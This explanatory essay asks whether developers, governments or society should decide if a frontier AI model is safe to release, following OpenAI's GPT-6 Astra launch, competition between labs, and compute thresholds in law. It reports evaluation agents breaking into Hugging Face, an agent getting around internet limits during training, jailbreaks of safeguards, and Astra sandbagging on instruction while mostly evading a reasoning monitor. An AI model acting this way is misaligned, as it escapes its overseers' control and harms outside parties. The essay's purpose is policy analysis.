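# Who should decide whether a frontier AI model is safe to release: developers, governments or society

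## What is a frontier-model release, and who decides on it today?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Some laws define the term more precisely, partly by the computing power used in training. The same model may write software, explain a blood test and look for errors in a contract, so its risks are hard to list in advance. The developer is the company or laboratory that trains the model and decides whether to release it. Release means giving people outside the developer access to the model, which can range from a preview for a few chosen customers to files that anyone can download.

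The decision to release a frontier model currently rests mainly with its developer. But a model that can break into computer systems or help someone make a weapon endangers people who never agreed to the risk and may never have heard of the product. This is why people disagree about whether the developer, governments or society at large should judge if a model is safe enough to release. The running example here is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched on 3 September 2026 after four weeks in which it published its reasoning at several points.

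### The stages of release

A developer's own staff test and use every model before any outsider does. This internal use is not yet a release, but it can already harm outsiders. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), in the summer of 2026 agents running one of the company's cyber evaluations compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Astra was not involved. A developer can stop internal use at any time, but it cannot undo a break-in that has already happened.

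The next stage is a limited preview, in which the developer chooses which organisations or testers get access. It knows who they are and can cut them off individually. General access opens the model to paying customers and to programmers who build it into their own products through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software call another. The model still runs on servers the developer controls, so the developer can tighten the safeguards overnight or withdraw the model. But it can't take back what users have already obtained from the model, such as an attack program, which would keep working after the model was withdrawn.

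An open-weight release is different because the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can then download the model and run it. The developer cannot recall those copies or add safeguards to them later. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect without anyone deciding to release the model, which is one reason OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of the model, and restricted access to them.

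So "can the developer reverse it?" has a clear no for open weights and a qualified yes for everything before.

### How OpenAI decided on Astra

OpenAI makes these decisions under a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. The framework addresses "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds for each capability. A model at the High threshold significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of route, with no ready precedent, and OpenAI promises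 safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to launch the model.

The decision starts with capability tests. OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model the framework covers, with a warning score set in advance for each evaluation, and can follow them with slower work by human experts. The results go into a Capabilities Report. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of such results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations on testing.

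Then someone has to compare the results with the threshold. A model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- With no human stepping in, it finds unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and builds working attacks on them, at every level of severity.
- Given nothing but a broad goal, it devises a new kind of attack on such targets and carries it out from start to finish.

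No single score settles whether a model does either of these, as the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and got in by using a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI then built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

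In the most telling tests, which were not scored, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to break into the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke through the operating system's defences in under 12 hours.

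Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone reading only Irregular's findings could argue that Astra fell short of the Critical threshold. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or more patience may reveal further abilities, and on 1 September it made the cautious judgment that Astra met the threshold.

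The next step is to add several layers of safeguards against both malicious users and a model that does harm on its own initiative. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests. It also added classifiers, which are smaller programs that detect and block dangerous content, and a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can halt a task. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model out of its refusals), Astra alone, without the classifiers, refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private firms attacked the full set of safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches, which had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that elicited help with building attacks. OpenAI says it mitigated these and continued testing.

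A Safeguards Report contains all this and an assessment of the remaining risk. OpenAI must then decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and on 1 September it announced that they did.

Two days later, OpenAI launched the model and published its system card, a long public account of the tests and safeguards. Outsiders could therefore read most of the evidence only after the decision had taken effect. The card's section on safeguards summarizes an internal report, and OpenAI left out details that might help attackers. Six days after launch, OpenAI expanded the card's account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

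OpenAI released Astra in stages, first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI opened Astra for advanced cyber work only to a small group of testers, and planned to widen that access later through Daybreak Blue, a tier for vetted defenders. When asked to write proof-of-concept exploits, small programs that demonstrate that a flaw is real, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. Since the same model can behave so differently, a release decision is partly a decision about who gets which version of its behaviour.

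### Who signs off

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the two reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects its recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. After the group made its recommendation on Astra, the leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

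People outside the company supply evidence at several points in this procedure, but they have no vote. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI brings in independent evaluators when it judges that a model warrants it and suitable evaluators are available. The advisory group may ask an independent expert for an opinion but is not required to.

Two government bodies also test frontier models: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers. Testing by both bodies began as a voluntary arrangement, and The Decoder, a technology news site, still described it as voluntary when OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025.

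The company also writes the rules it decides by. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to halting further development of any model at the Critical cyber level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. It expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. Its actions in the summer of 2026 were more piecemeal. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It held back its largest training run until 28 August, when it had new security requirements in place. One can read this as keeping the promise in substance or as following a softer version of it, but in either case OpenAI judged its own compliance.

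By then OpenAI was revising the framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company had dissolved the preparedness team that owned the framework in July, and described this as streamlining ahead of a possible stock-market listing.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

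The phrase "sufficiently minimize" covers both how large the remaining risk is and whether it is worth bearing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet the company's legal duties, separates these questions. Under "systemic risk analysis", OpenAI estimates how severe and how probable a harm is. Under "systemic risk acceptance determination", it decides whether the remaining risk is within acceptable levels and records why it finds the risk acceptable. It does not deploy a model that exceeds those levels. That part of the document gives no figure for how probable a catastrophe would have to be for OpenAI not to deploy a model.

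OpenAI, for example, launched Astra with a known weakness. One safeguard depends on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. In its launch-day *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told the models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it, a monitor that saw only their reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases with Astra and nearly all with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model ever tried this covertly.

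But these results come mostly from tests in which people instructed the model to evade its monitors. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack in one set of trials. UK AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would. The institute had limited time and could not complete its evaluations of this question in agentic settings, where a model works through many steps by itself.

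All of that is part of the estimate. Other researchers could improve it by repeating the tests, disputing the method or running the tests UK AISI didn't finish. But no experiment could have settled whether OpenAI should launch on 3 September or wait for the unfinished tests. Launching had risks, but waiting would have delayed defenders from using Astra to find and fix flaws before attackers do. Weighing these against each other is risk acceptance, and it depends on how much one cares about each and on who stands to lose.

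In its planning for Astra, OpenAI considered an attack program that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance costing billions. The damage from any of these would fall largely on people who use electricity and banks, rather than on OpenAI. OpenAI accepted the risk on behalf of these people, who had no part in the decision.

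In practice, the two questions overlap. Someone has to choose the warning levels used in the estimate, and OpenAI admits that this was difficult for several of its new biology tests. It settled on provisional levels after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A lower level would have triggered a warning sooner, so choosing the levels already involved a judgment about how much caution is right. The distinction is still worth keeping because expertise matters much more for estimating risk than for deciding how much of it to accept. OpenAI's engineers probably know better than anyone what Astra can do, but that doesn't make them the best judges of how much danger other people should accept.

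### Two forms of the claim

In its strong form, the claim that release safety is a collective matter holds that no release is safe without wider agreement. The best argument for this is that "safe" in practice means the risk is low enough to accept, not that there is no risk. A vote doesn't change what a model can do, but it can show whether the people who bear the risk accept it. If they haven't accepted it, a developer that declares its model safe speaks only for itself. On this view, Astra's launch was not safe in the full sense, however good the test results were.

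The weak form of this view is that developers should not set the acceptable level of risk alone. Someone who holds it can trust every measurement in OpenAI's system card, and even think the launch was right, but still object that OpenAI alone decided what "sufficiently" meant. The weak form does not specify who else should have a say, or whether they should be able to stop a release.

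## Why might a developer's own judgment not be enough?

A developer that tests carefully and means well might still make the wrong decision about a release, or have no right to make it alone. Critics give four reasons. Outsiders would bear most of the damage from a bad release, a company that waits loses ground to competitors, nobody else can check evidence that only the developer holds, and the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. Unlike the others, the last reason would still apply if every release so far had been the right decision.

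### The case made in 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) set out an early and detailed version of this case. Its 24 listed authors came from universities and policy institutes as well as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and did not necessarily endorse every claim. They worried about externalities, the costs that a company's activity imposes on people who are neither its customers nor its owners.

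"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, gives three reasons why frontier models are harder to regulate than ordinary software. First, dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and people may discover a model's quirks long after its release. Years after OpenAI launched its early model GPT-3, a user found a string of text that made it malfunction. Second, safeguards are unreliable because users keep finding ways around them. Third, models spread quickly. When Meta shared the weights of its LLaMa model with approved researchers in 2023, people posted them on public websites within a week.

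Anderljung and colleagues concluded that self-regulation would probably not be enough. They wanted governments to help set safety standards, obtain information about what developers were building and make sure developers met those standards, possibly by licensing the riskiest models. But they didn't think the models of 2023 had yet shown the dangerous abilities that worried them, and they thought licensing those models could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also warned that premature rules could become rigid before anyone understood the technology, and that a regulator without enough expertise could serve the industry it oversees.

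So their case for licensing depended on models becoming more dangerous. OpenAI's judgment in September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity largely meets that condition, but it doesn't address the warning about weak regulators.

### Harm to outsiders

A release can be good for the developer but bad for society as a whole, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a release would earn the developer $1bn and be worth another $2bn to users, but carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that does $500bn of damage. If the developer has only $50bn, it can't pay for more than that, and the victims bear the rest. The expected damage is $5bn, which exceeds the total benefit of $3bn, but the developer's expected loss is at most $0.5bn, which is less than the $1bn it would earn.

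The developer's expected loss is 1% of $50bn, or $0.5bn. It earns $1bn, so it expects to gain $0.5bn overall and releases the model. For society, the possible loss is the full $500bn, so the expected loss is $5bn against $3bn in benefits, a net loss of $2bn. The developer has neither lied nor miscalculated, but it has counted only its own gains and losses.

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer expects | Society expects |
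|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | to gain $0.95bn | to gain $2.5bn |
| 1% | to gain $0.5bn | to lose $2bn |
| 3% | to lose $0.5bn | to lose $12bn |

At a 0.1% chance, the developer and society both gain, and at 3% both lose. The developer breaks even at 2% and society at 0.6%, so their interests conflict only between those two figures. Two people who care equally about outsiders could therefore disagree about a release because they estimate the chance differently. It is hard to tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance when the event has never happened, and the company making the estimate earns more if its estimate is low.

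An obvious remedy is to make the developer pay for the harm it causes. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a proposal for US federal law, relies on existing common law for this, along with duties to disclose safety practices. But in the example no court can collect more than $50bn. Some developers have far more to lose. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) puts the value of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at about $1.5 trillion at its stock-market listing in November 2026. But a company's shares may be worth little after it has caused a catastrophe, so much of that money might not be available to victims.

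A developer that had to pay the full $500bn for a catastrophe could also become too cautious, because it would not count the $2bn benefit to users. It would refuse any release with more than a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, including some that would benefit society.

The best reply to the outsider argument is that outsiders benefit from releases too. When a bank uses Astra to find a flaw in its software, its customers are safer without having paid OpenAI anything. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, adds that experiments by AI companies are the key to finding ways to fix AI's flaws. He wants a legal system that tolerates errors as long as they are "small and diverse" and people learn from them. His argument is good when the error is a chatbot giving a few users bad tax advice, but much weaker when a single error could cost $500bn.

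The best-known case so far of harm to an outsider is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledges that the incident hurt nobody and had minimal economic cost. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned with human intentions, could have done catastrophic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast from a competitor of OpenAI, though Amodei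 says that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

The case shows that a developer's mistakes can harm people who have no connection to it. But the agents did their damage during testing, so an official who approves releases would have stepped in too late to prevent it. Frazier could also argue that the error was tolerable, because it was small and OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards.

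### Competition between developers

A developer that would rather wait may still release a model if it expects a rival to release one first. If it waited, it would lose customers, and the dangerous capability would reach the public anyway. Amodei calls this a race to the bottom.

His own company, Anthropic, is an example. It used to pledge in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

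This change has a sensible defence. If everyone else carries on, a pause by a careful company may just leave the frontier to less careful ones. But the change also makes the risk that Anthropic accepts depend partly on how fast OpenAI and Google are moving, which is what critics of self-regulation fear.

The best reply is that companies can also compete to be safe, which Amodei calls a race to the top. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its responsible practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the effect is real and usually good. But he also thinks Anthropic's idea of the top is still woefully inadequate, and that the company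 speeds up the race in capabilities in order to compete on safety.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 supports the reply better than anything a company says about itself. Besides the training pauses that preceded Astra's launch, it announced a wider one in September, after an agent got around the limits on its internet access during training. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that the pause also covered evaluating OpenAI's most capable models and running them with tools.

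Competitive pressure does not always override a developer's safety concerns. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Still, OpenAI took these steps after an incident or a worrying test result, and it kept the decision on when to resume training for itself. The pauses show that a developer can hold back, but people who don't already trust OpenAI's judgment have no assurance that it will do so next time.

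A pause by one company also doesn't stop the others. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. When Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks that autumn, Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company can probably pause for a few weeks without falling far behind, but it is much less clear whether it could do so for a year.

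### When every developer means well

Even if AI companies stopped competing and cared only about the common good, some dangerous releases would still happen. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why, and calls the problem the unilateralist's curse. When each member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on its own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is best.

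If five developers have each built a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging its model as safe, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one releases its model. The outcome for the public therefore depends on the judgment of the most optimistic developer. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

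Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages members of a group from acting alone. For example, if a release needed the agreement of three out of five developers, and each independently mistook a dangerous model for a safe one 10% of the time, the group would approve a dangerous model less than 1% of the time.

These figures depend on the errors being independent, but real developers probably make some of the same errors because they read the same research, hire from each other and use similar tests. If all five always erred together, the chance of a dangerous release would be 10% with or without a vote. The 41% is therefore better treated as an illustration than as an estimate for the AI industry.

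A single central authority would avoid the curse: with the same 10% error rate, it would let through 10% of dangerous models rather than 41%. But if it also misjudged 10% of safe and useful models as dangerous, those models would reach nobody. If five independent developers were equally prone to that mistake, a safe and useful model would be withheld from everyone only once in 100,000 cases, because all five would have to misjudge it.

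Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, made a political version of this objection to Amodei's proposals. According to Freedom Bunker, he called the regulator the plan's single point of failure and complained that Amodei had written pages on aligning AI but nothing on aligning the officials who could switch it off. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to the original argument, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support conformity.

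A developer that wrongly publishes a model's weights can't undo the release, whereas an authority that wrongly blocks a model can change its mind a month later, with the loss of a month's benefits. The case for requiring someone besides the developer to agree is therefore strongest for open weights, and weaker for a model that stays on the developer's own servers.

### Information that only the developer holds

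A developer can see its model's raw test results, its failures in internal use and the weak points in its safeguards. Outsiders see what the developer chooses to publish, and in Astra's case they saw most of it only after the decision. They therefore find it hard to tell whether an assessment was thorough or just convenient for the developer. This is why Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to consider mandatory reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers, whatever they decided about licensing.

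A defender of self-regulation can argue from the same facts that the developer should decide, because it knows the most and a regulator would be guessing or repeating what the company told it. Anderljung and colleagues take this danger seriously, warning that a gap in expertise between regulators and companies makes it more likely that the companies will capture the regulator.

Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside the companies, with access much like an employee's. They would examine training as well as finished models, and could publish their findings with limited restrictions for security and confidentiality, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

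Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that placing outside evaluators inside AI companies would work without the force of law. Banks accept supervisors because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also sees a problem with pay. If evaluators earned a fifth of what the Anthropic employees at the next desk earn for the same skills, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earned as much, the money would come from people with a stake in the company. He expects the evaluators to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed, more than bank supervisors. He fears capture as much as the defender of self-regulation does, but he sees it as a reason to give evaluators legal backing.

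The events of July also cast doubt on how much the developer knows. The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI had the best access to its own agents, but according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), it did not find out until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended, that they had probably been responsible.

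Developers can also be mistaken about what a finished model can do. Anderljung and colleagues quote Amodei as saying that some of a model's abilities emerge only after a million people have used it. This weakens a developer's claim to know best before a release, but a government panel wouldn't know either. Releasing a model in careful stages may be the only way for anyone to find out.

### The consent of those exposed

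In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company decided not to release the model widely. It gave access to a few providers of critical infrastructure and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems.

Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* approves of Anthropic's decision against a wide release, but objects that no regulator could have required it and no government could have stopped Anthropic from choosing otherwise. The public was "relieved—rather than protected". This objection applies even when a developer handles a dangerous model expertly.

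The best reply is that nobody can ask everyone's permission. People who live near an airport did not individually agree to the planes overhead. Societies make such decisions through elected governments, and if a government has considered the matter and left releases to developers, the developers are acting within limits that the public's representatives chose. For instance, Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down. Frazier even uses consent to argue against some regulation, writing that when Congress does nothing, California's AI laws in effect govern 300 million Americans who never consented to them.

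But a government's failure to act is weak evidence that the public agrees, particularly when surveys suggest otherwise. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites a finding that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. Frazier's point also does not answer the main objection, because if Californian voters should not decide for the rest of the country, it is hard to see why a Californian company's managers should.

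Consent doesn't guarantee a safe outcome. An elected government could properly authorise a release that a cautious developer would have held back. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophe should therefore be careful about relying on the argument from consent.

### Developers who ask for public action

Many people inside the companies share these doubts about leaving the decision to developers. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies.

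The letter's signers wrote that "industry, government, and society at large may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). CNN reported that they wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. This was a smaller request than the immediate slowdown described in some coverage. Such tools might matter a great deal later, but supporting them did not commit any company to delaying a product.

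The industry was divided even on this. The week before, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had backed a letter that presented open weights as the path to safety. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the day Zhao signed the pacing letter, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

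Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because the Hugging Face incident showed how badly agents could behave. He said Anthropic would take in embedded evaluators immediately. He proposed that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle, and that governments seek wider agreement with authoritarian states. He added that society "must have a say" in how people use the technology, and that a slower pace would give it time to deliberate.

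Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. A day later he welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that companies need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports. Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, noting that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Like OpenAI's pauses, Meta's delay supports self-regulation because the company chose to wait when it found a reason to.

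These calls could also be good for business. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere, but says every proposal in his plan benefits Anthropic. By Karpf's account, Anthropic was winning the race at the time and already did much of the testing it wanted the government to require of everyone. An agreed slowdown would tend to preserve the leader's position. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors partly because companies can profit from holding back together.

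Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, and Karpf remarks that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Hot Air, a conservative commentary site, accuses him more harshly of wanting to regulate his competitors through evaluators with close ties to Anthropic. Altman, by contrast, ruled out a listing for OpenAI in 2026 and cited safety. That may have been a small concession, since International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* reports that his finance chief had already told staff a listing could come as early as 2027.

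Anthropic has made some sacrifices that one would not expect if the companies' calls were only marketing. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January and moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, with more than 100 to follow. The law that Amodei outlined on 30 November would also let the authorities block Anthropic's own models.

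The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that the rules Anthropic proposed in June would apply only to developers with very large training runs and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. Start-ups would be exempt, so the usual story about large companies using regulation to crush small ones doesn't fit well either. But the rules would cover a challenger that grew large enough to threaten Anthropic, so they could still protect the leaders from the rivals they have most reason to fear.

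The sacrifices have been modest too. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing top models through the autumn. We can't tell from the gap between what Anthropic does and what it asks of everyone whether the company is hypocritical or sincere. It looks like hypocrisy, but a sincere company would do the same if it could manage 14 days alone and 90 only when its rivals had to wait as well.

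The case for outside judgment doesn't depend on whether Amodei is sincere. InfoCom reports his argument that the public is in danger if even one company retreats from its voluntary commitments, yet his own company, Anthropic, had dropped such a commitment in February. If he is sincere, this shows that competition can lead even a company that wants to be careful to drop its commitments. If he isn't, there is even less reason to leave the decision to him, and good reason, as Karpf argues, not to let the companies write the rules.

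## How do laws single out frontier models?

A government that wants a say in releases must first define which models its rules cover. Most AI models do harmless things such as sorting email, and many come from small companies, universities and hobbyists. If all these developers had to produce the tests and reports that OpenAI produced for Astra, many would give up, and officials would spend their time reviewing harmless software. So lawmakers try to put the heavy duties on the few developers whose mistakes could do great damage.

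Similarly, US banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve than smaller ones, as Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier frontier AI bill.

In the report, a threshold is a rule that compares one quantity with a fixed value and puts extra duties on whoever exceeds that value. The quantity can describe the developer, the cost of building the model, the model's abilities or its impact on the world. Whichever quantity lawmakers choose is a proxy for danger, which nobody can measure directly.

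### Training compute

Most frontier AI laws start with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, usually a word or part of one. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

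Take a model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and California's is ten times higher, at 10^26. This model is well above the EU's threshold but only about a third of the way to California's. To reach California's with the same number of parameters, the developer would have to train on about 42 trillion tokens.

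The formula assumes that the model uses every parameter for every token. A sparse model uses only a small part of its network for each token. If the model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds. The formula also leaves out later rounds of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. California's law includes these rounds in the total.

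The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, since it has to budget for the computers anyway. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. An early estimate lets the developer prepare for the rules that will apply, and it allows a law to attach duties to the training itself. Bommasani and colleagues add that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, and that companies running the data centres may be able to check a developer's figure.

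But training compute predicts risk poorly. Models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of it, so a single threshold can't indicate the same risk for all of them. A regulator also can't tell from training compute who will have access to a model, how many people will use it, or how much computation it will use on a task after training, as in Astra's long attack on a browser.

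A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a developer that needs 10^26 operations to build a dangerous model this year would need 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. By then, a model with the same dangerous ability would fall well below California's threshold and only just above the EU's.

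Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross any given threshold with models that are no longer exceptional. A threshold of 10^26 operations can therefore become too high to catch some dangerous models and, at the same time, too low to single out frontier models. Raising it would exclude more of the unexceptional models but would also miss more of the dangerous ones.

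Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, also makes training compute harder to count. The smaller model may take little compute to train, but it picks up some of what the larger one learned using much more. It isn't obvious whether the smaller model's total should include the operations used to train the larger one.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use training compute alone, and that it works best as an easy first filter to identify developers who may deserve a closer look. More than 60 people and organisations commented on their draft. Among those who discussed compute thresholds, some called them useful and necessary and others wanted a firmer rejection, but all agreed that the thresholds had significant flaws.

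Using a compute threshold as a first filter makes sense for models that exceed it but aren't dangerous, because a closer review can clear them. It misses dangerous models below the threshold, because no one reviews them. A law that relies on compute therefore needs another way to cover those models.

### Company size, measured ability and reach

Lawmakers use revenue mainly to spare companies that can't afford a compliance department. Bommasani and colleagues advise against ordinary company-size tests because small organisations can build influential and risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed. Even OpenAI and Anthropic can look small by measures such as headcount. A size test can also cover a huge company in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

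The last objection has little force against most of the American rules, because they apply a revenue test only to developers already above the compute threshold. They wouldn't cover a supermarket chain that built its own chatbot, for example. But the first objection stands, because a developer's lack of revenue doesn't make its model less dangerous.

Spending is a better guide than revenue to what a developer can build and afford. A laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell has no revenue, but it can pay for safety tests. SB 1047 used a training cost of $100 million as a threshold. But costs are hard to compare between developers, because one may own its chips while another rents them. Bommasani and colleagues think compute may still be the best cost measure for that reason.

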